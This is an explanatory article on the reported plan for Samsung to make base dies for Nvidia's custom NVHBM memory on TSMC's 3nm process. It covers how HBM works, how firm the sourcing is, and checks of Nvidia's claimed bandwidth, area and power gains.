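# Samsung's reported use of TSMC's 3nm process for Nvidia's NVHBM base dies

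## How high-bandwidth memory is built and what the base die does

On 18 October 2026, the Seoul Economic Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that Samsung Electronics will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process to make base dies for NVHBM, Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, is the main rival of Samsung's contract chipmaking business. The two companies have not worked together to make such memory before, according to the newspaper's report as cited in Reuters' *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia’s next-generation memory chips* (2026).

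High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips that sits beside a processor and connects to it over a very wide link. Each chip in the stack is a single piece of silicon, called a die. The core dies store the data, and the base die beneath them carries signals between them and the processor.

### Why AI chips need memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a memory can deliver per second. It matters so much to AI because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a large amount of data from memory. HBM holds the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers fixed by training, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far. To produce each token, the processor reads all the weights and the user's cache, and uses each weight only once, according to *TileLens* (2026), a paper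 on memory systems. This involves little arithmetic relative to the amount of data read, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can produce text.

A small model with 8 billion two-byte weights occupies 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 processor can read at most 3,350 gigabytes per second from its HBM, so one pass over the weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds. This limits a single user to about 210 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic circuits are. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of about this size, serving one user, on four Nvidia processors. The H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached 81%. For small models serving one user, faster memory therefore helps less than this calculation suggests.

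Data centres usually serve many users at once, so one read of the weights can serve several of them. This eases the limit, but each user's cache must still be read separately. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this phase of a model's work inherently memory bound and expect the bandwidth shortage to get worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. The 80-fold figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI work hardly uses, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but arithmetic speed has clearly grown faster than bandwidth.

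### The stack from top to bottom

The core dies are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which holds each bit as a small electric charge. The number allowed in a stack is set by JEDEC, an industry body in which more than 360 companies agree on common specifications for electronic parts. Its April 2025 standard for HBM4, the sixth generation, allows 4, 8, 12 or 16 core dies of 24 or 32 gigabits each, so the largest stack stores 64 gigabytes (16 × 32 gigabits ÷ 8 bits per byte). TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a stack already in use, a Micron part of the previous generation with twelve 24-gigabit core dies on top of a base die, which stores 36 gigabytes.

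Through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the layers. SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, describes a TSV as an electrode that passes vertically through the chips, and a design can have thousands. TSVs carry power and signals through the stack, and only the top die has none, because nothing lies above it. They also take up space that could hold data. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DDR4 chips. A gigabyte of HBM3 therefore needs nearly twice as much silicon as a gigabyte of that DDR4.

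The base die sits on an interposer, a thin slab, usually of silicon, that holds the stacks and the processor side by side and carries the wiring between them. A stack of HBM3E, the fifth generation, has more than a thousand wires to the processor, and HBM4 has 2,048 for data alone. As Patel and colleagues explain, neither a circuit board nor an ordinary chip package can fit so many wires into so little space. The stacks must also be right next to the processor, because longer wires would be slower and use more energy. Each stack therefore takes up part of the processor's edge. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) uses an estimate of about 8 millimetres for HBM4, and Patel and colleagues note that only two of the four edges are available for memory. The limited edge space is one reason for stacking memory vertically.

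TSMC builds such assemblies with a method called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Tiny metal bumps bond the separate chips to a silicon interposer, and the whole assembly then goes onto a conventional package, according to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*. TSMC's *CoWoS®* says the company has used the method in volume since 2012. Shortages of this kind of packaging capacity have repeatedly limited the output of AI processors, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). TSMC was also handling memory makers' products through CoWoS long before the reported deal. Up to HBM3E, customers delivered the DRAM and the base dies, and TSMC mounted them next to the processors, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Holding the Fate of Samsung and SK HBM Simultaneously* (November 2024). The base die is part of the memory itself and is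 made before this packaging step.

### Where the bandwidth comes from

The bandwidth of one stack follows from two numbers, the width of its interface (how many bits travel side by side) and the rate at which each data pin sends them:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = interface width in bits × rate per pin in gigabits per second ÷ 8

JEDEC's HBM4 standard specifies a 2,048-bit interface that runs at 8 gigabits per second per pin. Multiplying the two and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 2,048 gigabytes per second for one stack, or about 2 terabytes per second.

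Nearly all of HBM's advantage lies in the first number. Ma and Patterson set an HBM4 stack running at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin beside a module of DDR5, the current memory of ordinary servers, at the same rate. The stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second and the module 51. Since the pins are equally fast, the 32-fold difference is entirely one of width, 2,048 bits against 64. Their figures for the six generations show how the two numbers have moved:

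| Generation | Year | Interface width (bits) | Highest rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most core dies per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 |

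For ten years the interface width stayed the same and every gain in bandwidth came from faster pins. HBM4 doubled the width, but its standard rate per pin is lower than the best HBM3E had reached. Memory makers have since exceeded the standard rate. In February, Samsung (2026) announced HBM4 that runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin and can reach 13. By the same formula, the higher rate gives 3,328 gigabytes per second, which agrees with the 3.3 terabytes per second that the company advertises. HBM4E, the seventh generation, is the faster successor to HBM4.

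### What a standard base die does

All of this traffic goes through the base die. *DL-PIM* (2025) lists its main parts. The PHY, or physical interface, contains the circuits that exchange signals with the processor. The TSVs in the middle of the die carry signals and power up to the core dies, and another area holds test circuits and their ports.

In standard HBM, the memory controller, the circuit that runs the memory, sits on the processor rather than on the base die, next to a second PHY at that end of the link. Yogananda and Li describe how it works. When the processor needs data, the controller first translates the address into a location in the stack: one of HBM4's 32 independent channels, then a bank (a block of memory cells), a row and a column. It holds the request until that bank is ready, then issues one command to open the row and another to read the column. It keeps to the minimum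 delays that DRAM needs between commands and arranges the queue so that the data wires stay busy. The commands leave through the processor's PHY, cross the interposer, enter the base die through its PHY and travel up the TSVs to the right core die. The data come back by the same route.

The controller must also order regular refreshes, which rewrite the data in DRAM before the charges storing it leak away, and more often when the stack is hot. It also counts row openings in each bank, because repeatedly opening one row can corrupt its neighbours, a fault known as RowHammer. Taller stacks have more banks, which adds to this work.

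A standard base die passes commands up to the core dies and data back down, leaving the scheduling to the memory controller on the processor. It is simple compared with a processor, but the memory still depends on it. In *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Zheng (郑, 2026) cites Wang Yuqi, an analyst at the research firm TrendForce, who calls the base die the only signal path between the core dies and the AI chip and says its stability directly affects the memory's performance. In NVHBM, the base die does more because Nvidia moves the controller into it from the processor.

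In standard HBM, the memory maker supplies the core dies and the base die, the processor's designer supplies the controller and the PHY at the other end, and JEDEC's specification governs the link between them, according to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026). A designer who follows the specification can, in principle, buy stacks from any of the three large suppliers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and use them with the same processor. In practice, Wang notes, every supplier's HBM must still pass tests with the AI chip and inside the CoWoS package, a stage the industry calls qualification. Custom HBM is less interchangeable because its base die follows a particular customer's design. The core dies need not change, and they remain standard in the custom version of HBM4E that Tom's Hardware describes.

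### Why the base die moved to logic processes

A process is the method a factory uses to make chips. The size in its name, such as 12nm or 3nm, once measured a real feature of the transistors but now only labels a generation. A smaller number generally means denser, faster transistors that use less power, but the wafers cost more. Processes also differ by purpose. DRAM processes are designed to fit in as many storage cells as possible, while logic processes are designed for the fast, efficient switching that processors need. Ma and Patterson observe that logic circuits are slower and use more power when made on a DRAM process than on a logic process.

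Up to HBM3E, this caused few problems. SK Hynix made its base dies with its own technology, and memory makers often produced base dies together with the DRAM. HBM4 then doubled the number of data pins, and so doubled the number of high-speed circuits beneath a heat-sensitive stack. Wang gives performance, power and heat as the reasons for moving to logic processes, and cites 12nm and 4nm as examples that some suppliers have used since HBM4. SK Hynix, which announced a partnership with TSMC in 2024, also wanted a logic process so that it could fit more functions into the base die's limited space.

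TSMC told a conference in Amsterdam that moving the base die from the DRAM process used for HBM3E to N12, its own 12nm-class process, would lower the die's operating voltage from 1.1 to 0.8 volts and make it about 1.5 times as efficient (TrendForce, 2025). The efficiency figure is a vendor's claim, since TSMC sells N12, but lowering the voltage does reliably save power. When TSMC presented its plans in 2024, AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* judged that memory factories could not make such advanced logic dies economically, if at all.

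According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, SK Hynix chose TSMC's N12 process for its base dies, Samsung used its own 4nm process, and Micron stayed with its own base-die technology. Micron's choice seems at odds with a 2024 Asia Business Daily article, which predicted that HBM4 base dies would be hard to make without a partner that had advanced logic processes. Samsung's option is the most expensive of the three, even with the discount that its contract manufacturing business can offer. It is hard to tell from outside whether the more expensive process made the memory faster, because Samsung also moved the core dies to a newer DRAM process called 1c and quadrupled the number of TSVs. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's engineers attribute the speed of 13 gigabits per second to the extra TSVs and to a circuit that evens out differences between the core dies.

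### Foundries, and Samsung's two businesses

Nvidia designs processors but owns no chip factories, so it depends on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the largest foundry, and it does not design or sell chips of its own, as LaPedus explains in *5 Takeaways From TSMC’s Technology Symposium*. Its customers therefore need not worry that it will bring out a competing product.

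Samsung's memory business develops and sells DRAM and HBM, while its foundry business competes with TSMC to make chips under contract. The foundry supplies the memory business with base dies for HBM4. Money Today (2026) reported in August that it makes them with the 4nm process at its Pyeongtaek site, which it also uses for the Groq 3 LPX, an AI product from outside the company. Samsung can therefore produce every layer of an HBM4 stack itself, while SK Hynix has to buy the base die from TSMC.

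## What the Seoul Economic Daily reported and how firm it is

Reuters, which relayed the Seoul Economic Daily's report on the day it appeared, attributes each claim to the newspaper, to the newspaper's unnamed sources or to Nvidia, and cites no source of its own for the deal. Some of the claims have more behind them than others:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| NVHBM has Nvidia's own memory controller in the base die and is meant to standardise the memory across several suppliers | Nvidia |
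| Nvidia has asked Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to use TSMC's process for NVHBM base dies | Unnamed industry sources |
| Nvidia has asked the same three companies to use sixth-generation DRAM for the core dies | Unnamed industry sources |
| Samsung will use TSMC's 3nm process for its NVHBM base dies | The newspaper |
| This would be the first time Samsung has worked with TSMC at the HBM manufacturing stage | The newspaper |
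| Samsung accepted Nvidia's requirements after an internal review | The newspaper |
| Samsung will keep its in-house production model for standard HBM and for other customers' custom products | The newspaper |
| Samsung is assessing whether its own foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity | One unnamed source |

Only the first claim comes from a company's own statement. The "industry sources" could be people at Samsung, Nvidia or another supplier. Few outsiders would know about an internal review at Samsung or its study of backup options, so at least one source was probably close to the company. That person might want to emphasize how much of the work stays in-house.

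Other outlets repeated the report within a day but added no evidence for it. Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026), for example, republishes the Reuters story. Two articles on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk also summarise the Korean report and include some details that Reuters leaves out.

### The request and Samsung's answer

The accounts differ slightly on how specific Nvidia's request was. Reuters links the 3nm process to Samsung's base dies, but says only that Nvidia asked the three suppliers to use TSMC's process. The first Newtalk article, Chang's (張, 2026) *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*, does the same. The second, Huang's (黃, 2026) *輝達一聲令下！三星破天荒首度當台積電客戶 3奈米製程成關鍵*, reports that Nvidia asked all three for 3nm.

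Huang's version better fits the reason both articles give, which is that suppliers make their base dies differently and the finished memory therefore performs unevenly. If the suppliers all used TSMC but chose different processes, some of that unevenness would remain.

The second half of the request, for "sixth-generation DRAM", is less of a change for Samsung, which already uses this DRAM in HBM4. The term means 1c, the sixth generation of 10-nanometre-class DRAM process. The industry counts HBM generations separately, and NVHBM builds on the seventh, HBM4E.

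The accounts all say that Samsung agreed to use TSMC's 3nm process, but only for NVHBM. They differ on the role of Samsung's own foundry. Reuters describes it as a possible backup if TSMC runs short of capacity, and Huang adds that the backup would use Samsung's 2nm process. Chang writes more broadly that Samsung has not ruled out using its own factories to develop and produce NVHBM.

Two days later, Park (박, 2026) wrote in *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'*, an article for the South Korean news site iNews24, that Samsung was moving towards partial use of TSMC's process for NVHBM. This also left the division of work unclear. "Partial" might mean that Samsung's foundry will make some of the base dies, or only that TSMC will make the base die while Samsung makes the rest of the product.

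Park attributes this to the industry and does not mention the Seoul Economic Daily. The article might be an independent report, or it might equally repeat what people in the industry had read two days earlier. It adds no detail about the request beyond what the October report gave, so it strengthens the evidence only slightly.

### What would be a first

The newspaper's claim that this would be a first applies only to the manufacture of the memory, not to TSMC's CoWoS packaging of finished stacks. Under the reported plan, the stack that Samsung sells would contain a chip made by TSMC.

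TSMC would probably make the base dies in its own factories, although Reuters' phrase, that Samsung will use TSMC's process to produce the dies, could suggest that Samsung would run the process itself. The reserve plan supports the first reading, since TSMC's capacity would not be a constraint if Samsung made the dies. A September article by Kwon (권, 2026), *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*, describes an arrangement then under discussion in which TSMC would make the base die and Samsung would combine it with its own DRAM.

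Some headlines went further than the report. The headline of Huang's article says Samsung is becoming a TSMC customer for the first time, while the article describes a first collaboration at the HBM manufacturing stage. The headline also implies that Samsung will place the order with TSMC, which the published accounts do not establish.

### What the companies have said

When Yicai, the Chinese business outlet, asked Samsung on 19 October whether the report was true, Samsung replied that it does not comment on matters involving customers, according to Zheng. Suppliers routinely give this answer whether or not a story is true, so it is weak evidence either way.

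Nvidia had already unveiled NVHBM on 26 August and, as Kwon notes, planned to design and validate it with the major memory makers. In a technical post quoted by Zheng, Nvidia says it is establishing a uniform implementation of NVHBM across several memory suppliers to reduce the engineering work of integrating and validating their parts. This makes a request for a common process plausible. But Nvidia mentions neither TSMC nor 3nm in its two August posts, so they confirm the product and its purpose but not the choice of foundry.

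The evidence of TSMC's role is firmer for the other two suppliers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, an article for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, that Micron has confirmed TSMC will manufacture its next-generation base die. SK Hynix already buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC. Neither fact proves that Nvidia asked for 3nm, but both companies were working with TSMC before the October report.

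Hsiao also mentions reports that SK Hynix was considering Intel as a second manufacturer alongside TSMC. This would conflict with Nvidia's reported request only if SK Hynix wanted Intel to make NVHBM base dies, because the request doesn't cover other products.

Samsung is the only supplier whose reported move to TSMC is based entirely on unnamed sources. The change would also be greatest for Samsung, because it makes its own HBM4 base dies.

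### From an open option to a reported decision

Samsung had been open to working with TSMC on HBM for almost two years. In November 2024, asiae.co.kr's *Collaboration with Competitor TSMC* reported that Samsung had decided it could produce HBM with TSMC's foundry if a customer wanted this. Nvidia's chief executive had recently named SK Hynix and Micron, but not Samsung, as memory suppliers on a results call, and had then mentioned Samsung in an interview. Many in the industry believed Samsung's decision had ended a deadlock in its negotiations with Nvidia. If they were right, Samsung had already put its memory sales to Nvidia ahead of work for its own foundry.

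Samsung's general plan was still to make base dies itself. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Samsung's head of memory development, Hwang Sang-jun, said that HBM4E keeps HBM4's in-house 4nm base dies and that HBM5 will move to Samsung's 2nm process, according to TrendForce, which cited the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Since NVHBM is a version of HBM4E, the October report describes an exception to this plan for one customer. Hwang's remarks also make Huang's mention of a 2nm reserve more believable, because Samsung was already preparing that process for base dies.

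After Nvidia unveiled NVHBM, commentators began to connect it with TSMC. On 5 September, Chen (陳, 2026) wrote in *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2* that Nvidia required TSMC's advanced processes for the base die and that this would be a severe blow to Samsung's strategy. Chen cites no source for the requirement and gives a range of processes from 5nm to 3nm, so Chen seems to have deduced it from the design. The central idea of the October report was therefore already circulating six weeks earlier, as a guess that an industry source could have picked up and repeated.

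At about the same time, Samsung was instead emphasising to investors the benefit of owning both a memory business and a foundry. In a series of meetings, it told institutional investors that this benefit would increase as customers' requirements became more complex with HBM4E and HBM5, according to a Goldman Sachs summary reported on 7 September by Park (박, 2026) in *삼성전자, HBM·파운드리 협력 강조…AI ASIC 시장 겨냥*. On its second-quarter results call in July, Samsung had also linked better foundry results to demand for HBM base dies.

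These statements do not rule out the reported deal, because Samsung can promote its own foundry and still accept TSMC when a particular customer insists. The statements do suggest that Samsung would have preferred not to use TSMC, which fits the newspaper's account of a request from Nvidia followed by an internal review.

The link between Samsung and TSMC became a news story in its own right on 16 September, when Hsiao wrote that Samsung was reportedly pairing its own foundry with TSMC for custom base dies. Kwon's article of the same day was more cautious. According to Kwon's industry sources, Samsung was keeping TSMC's process open as an option alongside its own foundry and had not finalised a contract with any particular customer. Kwon discussed NVHBM as an example of the trend towards custom memory, but did not say that Samsung might use TSMC for it.

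The October report was much more specific, naming the customer, the product and the process and describing the same request to all three suppliers. In September, TSMC and Samsung's foundry were alternatives from which a customer might choose. According to the October report, Samsung had decided after a review to use TSMC for NVHBM, with its own foundry as a possible reserve.

The earlier reports point in the same direction, which makes the October report easier to believe. But they are stronger evidence that Samsung was willing to use TSMC than that it has agreed to. None of the accounts mentions a signed contract, and talks can change after they are reported.

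### How analysts and the press responded

The Chinese and South Korean coverage disagreed about how much Samsung would lose. A person in the memory industry played down the change, telling Yicai that the base die is not part of the memory proper, that memory makers still produce the core memory, and that they can also sell standard HBM. The first point is debatable, since every stack contains a base die and cannot work without it. The person also said that Nvidia made its request as part of the move to custom HBM. This sounds like confirmation of the request, but the person may only have been commenting on the news.

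TrendForce analyst Wang Yuqi told Yicai that memory makers and chip designers will design custom base dies together, and that TSMC might manufacture them. Zheng concludes that NVHBM suppliers could no longer design and produce the whole stack themselves, but that it would be too simple to say they are handing the core of the business to TSMC.

Park was more worried about Samsung in the article of 20 October, which says that AMD and Broadcom, which also design AI chips, might ask for TSMC's process too. Samsung could then win memory orders but still have to send the base dies elsewhere, and it would lose the advantage of offering memory, foundry work and packaging as a single service. Broadcom matters because it signed a memorandum with Samsung in July for more than $200 billion of cooperation in memory and foundry work through 2030. Park does not report that either company has made such a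 request, and according to the October report, Samsung is keeping other customers' custom products in-house.

Two researchers at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, think the deeper change is in who designs the memory. One of them, electrical engineering professor Kim Joung-ho, said in a lecture at the National Assembly that memory makers used to develop a product and then sell it, but now take an order first and design for it. The designs for Nvidia, AMD and Google all differ.

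Yoon Ji-won, a researcher at the university's Teralab, told Park that memory makers still hold most of the initiative and that chip designers are so far only making requests. But if customers design most of the base die's functions, memory makers could end up concentrating on core dies. Yoon advises memory makers to agree clearly with customers on which parts of the design belong to whom. The risk does not depend on the foundry, because Nvidia's controller would be in the base die even if Samsung made it.

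In Taiwan, Huang presented the report as a sign of Nvidia's power over its suppliers and of a larger role for TSMC in high-end memory. Huang cautioned that the details came mainly from South Korean media citing industry sources, and the production schedule and order sizes were still unconfirmed.

### A later report about TSMC and DRAM

On 9 November, Seo (서, 2026) wrote in *엔비디아가 부른 TSMC 'D램 개발'…삼성·SK '메모리 3강' 흔드나* that TSMC was reportedly considering producing 3D DRAM, a future type of memory with a three-dimensional structure, at Nvidia's request. TSMC mass-produced ordinary DRAM about 30 years ago.

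This concerns the memory itself, not the NVHBM base die, so it does not confirm the October report. If correct, it would challenge Samsung more directly, because TSMC would be making 3D DRAM and competing in Samsung's main memory business. In the reported NVHBM arrangement, TSMC takes over a logic chip and Samsung still makes all the DRAM.

### What the report left out

The published accounts of the October report give no volume, price or start date. Without a volume, outsiders cannot tell whether TSMC would make base dies for a small first batch or for a large part of Samsung's HBM output. The start date is also hard to infer. An analyst Yicai interviewed earlier expected some large HBM customers to adopt custom designs in 2027, but that forecast was for custom HBM in general. Samsung's parts would also have to pass Nvidia's qualification before large deliveries could begin.

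The technical description is incomplete too. "3nm" refers to a family of TSMC processes, and the accounts do not say which one. They also do not explain how Nvidia and Samsung would divide the design of the base die beyond the memory controller, which Nvidia supplies.

The accounts also do not identify which company would sign the contract with TSMC. If Samsung signed it, Samsung would have to secure capacity at its main foundry rival and pay for the base dies before it could sell the memory, then include their cost in the price of the finished stack. If Nvidia signed it, Nvidia would secure the capacity, buy the dies and supply them to Samsung for assembly, and Samsung would be paid for the core dies and for building the stack.

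## How NVHBM changes the base die

NVHBM moves the memory controller into the base die and replaces the standard link between the stack and the processor with one that Nvidia designed. Nvidia is offering the memory first to companies that design their own AI accelerator chips, which it calls XPUs.

### A read request in standard HBM and in NVHBM

Suppose an XPU needs a small block of a model's weights. In standard HBM, the controller on the XPU turns the request into row and column commands and sends them across the interposer. The link therefore carries every command the DRAM needs, including regular refreshes, as well as the data.

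To read data in NVHBM, the XPU only has to send a request across the interposer, in effect an address and an instruction to read. The controller in the base die schedules the request and sends the row and column commands up the TSVs. Refresh commands also stay within the stack. The data come down to the base die and cross the link to the XPU. This all follows from the controller's new position, but Nvidia has not published the link's protocol, so the exact form of the messages is unknown.

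The new position also removes the need for a standard link. Counterpoint Research argues that using JEDEC's common specification means accepting a very wide and slow interface. For NVHBM, Nvidia designs the controller, interface and protocol as a single design, which the memory makers build to order. Nvidia can therefore design the link for speed without making it work with other companies' controllers.

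The DRAM cells get no faster, and opening a row takes as long as before. The controller is now closer to the cells, but a faster link needs extra circuits to pack the data at one end and unpack it at the other, which adds a little delay. Nvidia gives no figure for the total delay between a request and its response, so it is unclear whether NVHBM shortens or lengthens it.

### Why a narrower link needs less space

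Since bandwidth depends on both width and rate, a designer can trade one for the other. For example, 512 wires at 32 gigabits per second each would carry as much data as standard HBM4's 2,048 wires at 8. These numbers are only illustrative, because Nvidia has not disclosed the width or rate of its link.

Every wire needs a metal bump to connect the chip to the interposer, and circuits at both ends to send and receive the signal. Because the bumps must be a minimum distance apart, two thousand of them, plus more for commands and power, fill a deep strip along the edge of the processor, where space is scarcest. Fewer wires need a smaller strip and are easier to route across the interposer. The space needed falls by a smaller proportion than the number of wires, though, because a circuit that sends 32 gigabits per second is larger and more complicated than one that sends 8.

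Nvidia says its design reduces the PHY and support area on the XPU by up to 67%. If the number of wires fell in proportion to that area, a third of them would remain. Each would have to run almost four times as fast (1.3 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 3.9) to carry the 30% more data that Nvidia also claims. The real increase is probably smaller, since "support area" may include the controller, which the design moves off the XPU.

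### Nvidia's figures

Nvidia compares NVHBM with standard HBM4E throughout:

| Measure | Claimed change |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per stack | Up to 30% more |
| HBM power | 15% less |
| PHY and support area on the XPU | Up to 67% less |
| Area for compute on the XPU's main die | Up to 25% more in some places, up to 30% in another |
| Overall performance per XPU | 30% more |
| XPUs in a 1-gigawatt data centre | Up to 15,000 more |

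The technical post gives the area for compute as 25% in its table of benefits and its sum of the performance gains, but as 30% in the discussion of its diagram. Nvidia's shorter announcement also gives 25%, so that figure is safer.

Even a 25% gain is large. On a die of fixed size, the gain depends on how much space the memory interface originally took up. If NVHBM frees 67% of that space, a 25% gain means the interface and its support circuits originally covered about 27% of the die (0.67 × 27 ÷ 73 ≈ 0.25). For a 30% gain, they would have had to cover about 31%.

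A talk Samsung gave in August at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, allows a rough comparison. According to an anonymous summary, 0dev's *Samsung Proposes Moving Memory Controllers and AI Compute to HBM Base Die*, controllers alone occupy 5% to 10% of a processor's area. The PHYs and other support circuits would then have to account for another 17% or more. That is conceivable for an XPU with many HBM stacks, but an XPU with only a few would gain much less. Nvidia also describes expanding the compute die into the space freed by the smaller interface, so part of the gain may come from a bigger die, which costs more money.

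In its technical post, Nvidia also mentions "up to 80% more usable silicon" across the whole layout and links this to simpler wiring on the interposer. It does not define "usable silicon", but the term can hardly mean compute area, which grows by at most 30%.

Nvidia does not fully explain its bandwidth claim. The link can only deliver data that the core dies supply, so they must also supply data 30% faster than in the HBM4E used for comparison. Either standard HBM4E core dies can already supply data faster than their link can carry it, or NVHBM needs faster core dies.

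Nvidia has not disclosed how fast the HBM4E in the comparison is. SK Hynix has previewed a standard HBM4E stack that delivers 4 terabytes per second, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*. With a 30% gain over that stack, NVHBM would reach 5.2 terabytes per second. If the comparison instead used a 3.2-terabyte-per-second stack, NVHBM would reach about 4.2, only slightly more than SK Hynix's standard part.

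HBM4E is not yet in mass production. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* dates Samsung's first samples to late May 2026 and SK Hynix's to around June, and forecasts volume shipments in 2027. Nvidia's figures are design claims, and nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of an NVHBM stack. Counterpoint Research considers only the 67% reduction to follow from something outsiders can check, the number of pins.

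### How much power it would save

Nvidia's claim about a 1-gigawatt data centre assumes XPUs that draw 2,000 watts each. One gigawatt is enough for 500,000 of them:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,000 W = 500,000 XPUs

Another 15,000 would be 3% more. To fit 515,000 XPUs into the same gigawatt, each may draw only about 1,942 watts, a saving of about 58 watts. Nvidia says NVHBM cuts HBM power by 15%, so the memory of one XPU must have drawn about 390 watts to begin with:

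58 W ÷ 0.15 ≈ 390 W

The memory would then use almost a fifth of the XPU's power. With eight stacks per XPU, each stack would use about 49 watts, although Nvidia does not say how many stacks it assumed.

The calculation assumes that the XPUs get the whole gigawatt, but a real data centre also has to power cooling, networks and ordinary processors. If 700 megawatts reached the XPUs, there would be 350,000 of them and room for about 10,500 more. The gain would still be 3%, which is useful to an operator that cannot get more electricity, but much smaller than one would expect from the other figures.

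It is also unclear what Nvidia counts as HBM power. The controller draws power on the XPU in standard HBM and inside the stack in NVHBM. A fair comparison would include the controller and both ends of the link in each case. If Nvidia counted only the power used in the stack, it included the controller for NVHBM but not for standard HBM, and the true saving would be larger than 15%. If it counted the controller only for standard HBM, the true saving would be smaller.

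### Whether each XPU would be 30% faster

Nvidia says the gains in bandwidth, area and power together make each XPU 30% faster "end-to-end". It does not name the model, workload or XPU behind this figure. The claim is easy to accept for work limited entirely by memory bandwidth, because 30% more bandwidth would by itself make such work 30% faster.

Work that isn't limited by memory bandwidth the whole time would gain less. Suppose bandwidth limits a program for half of its running time and arithmetic limits it for the other half. A 30% increase in bandwidth alone would cut the running time to 0.5 ÷ 1.3 + 0.5 ≈ 0.88 of the original, making the program about 13% faster. The extra bandwidth doesn't speed up work limited only by arithmetic, as can be the case in training or when a model first processes a long prompt.

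The additional area could make up some of the difference. If the designer filled all of it with arithmetic circuits running at full speed, work limited only by arithmetic would become up to 25% faster, and the mixed program about 27% faster. But the extra circuits would need more power, and the memory has freed only about 58 watts. An XPU already at its power limit would have to run its circuits more slowly. Slower circuits use less energy per operation, so the XPU would still get faster, though probably by well under 25%.

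On these assumptions, an XPU could gain at most 30%, and only when bandwidth is the sole limit. Even work that looks limited by memory may gain less. The small models described earlier left most of an H100's peak bandwidth unused when serving one user, so a higher peak would have done little for them. NVHBM should help most with large models that already use most of the available bandwidth.

### Heat, cost and dependence on Nvidia

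In NVHBM, the controller and the fast link circuits give off heat directly beneath the core dies. The bottom of the stack could therefore get hotter even if the package as a whole uses less power. Hot DRAM needs extra refreshes, which use energy and keep banks from serving reads. Nvidia says NVHBM gives the XPU thermal headroom, but it publishes no temperatures for the stack.

The base die also has to hold more circuits. Nvidia's narrower PHY saves some space at this end of the link too, but the controller still needs room. The designer can make the base die larger or use a process with smaller transistors. A larger die takes up more of the package, which defeats part of the purpose, so a finer process is attractive even though its wafers cost more. A finer process would also reduce the power the controller draws beneath the DRAM. The reported choice of 3nm makes sense for both reasons, but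 a less advanced process might also be good enough, and Nvidia has not said which one the design needs.

Nobody has published a price for an NVHBM base die. The buyer would pay more for each stack but get more usable area on the XPU, which is usually the most expensive die in the package. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the extra area the designer can use.

Dependence on Nvidia may be the largest drawback for some buyers. An XPU designed only for NVHBM has no standard controller or PHY, so its designer could not switch to ordinary HBM without changing the chip. Nvidia plans to have several memory makers supply NVHBM, which would protect a buyer if any one of them failed, but all of them would still be selling Nvidia's design, and Nvidia's own GPUs compete with the buyer's XPU. The buyer also gives up control over how the controller schedules requests, which some companies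 might want to tune for their own models.

### Custom HBM before Nvidia

Weng's (2026) DIGITIMES analysis, *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, describes NVHBM as a managed form of custom HBM, not a new kind of memory. That description is fair because the data are still stored in stacked DRAM, and several companies had already proposed changing the base die beneath it.

Marvell, an American company that designs chips for cloud providers, announced its own custom HBM in December 2024. As Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* explains, it would replace the JEDEC interface with a faster serial link and require a new controller, a new PHY and a redesigned base die. The claims resemble Nvidia's, although the two companies chose different measures:

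| | Marvell, December 2024 | Nvidia, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area for logic on the XPU | Up to 25% more | Up to 25% or 30% more |
| Power | Up to 70% less for the memory interface | 15% less for HBM |
| Bandwidth | 20 terabits per second per millimetre of chip edge, against 5 for HBM at the time | Up to 30% more per stack |
| Stacks beside the XPU | Up to 33% more | No figure |
| Memory makers | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | Several, not named in the announcement |

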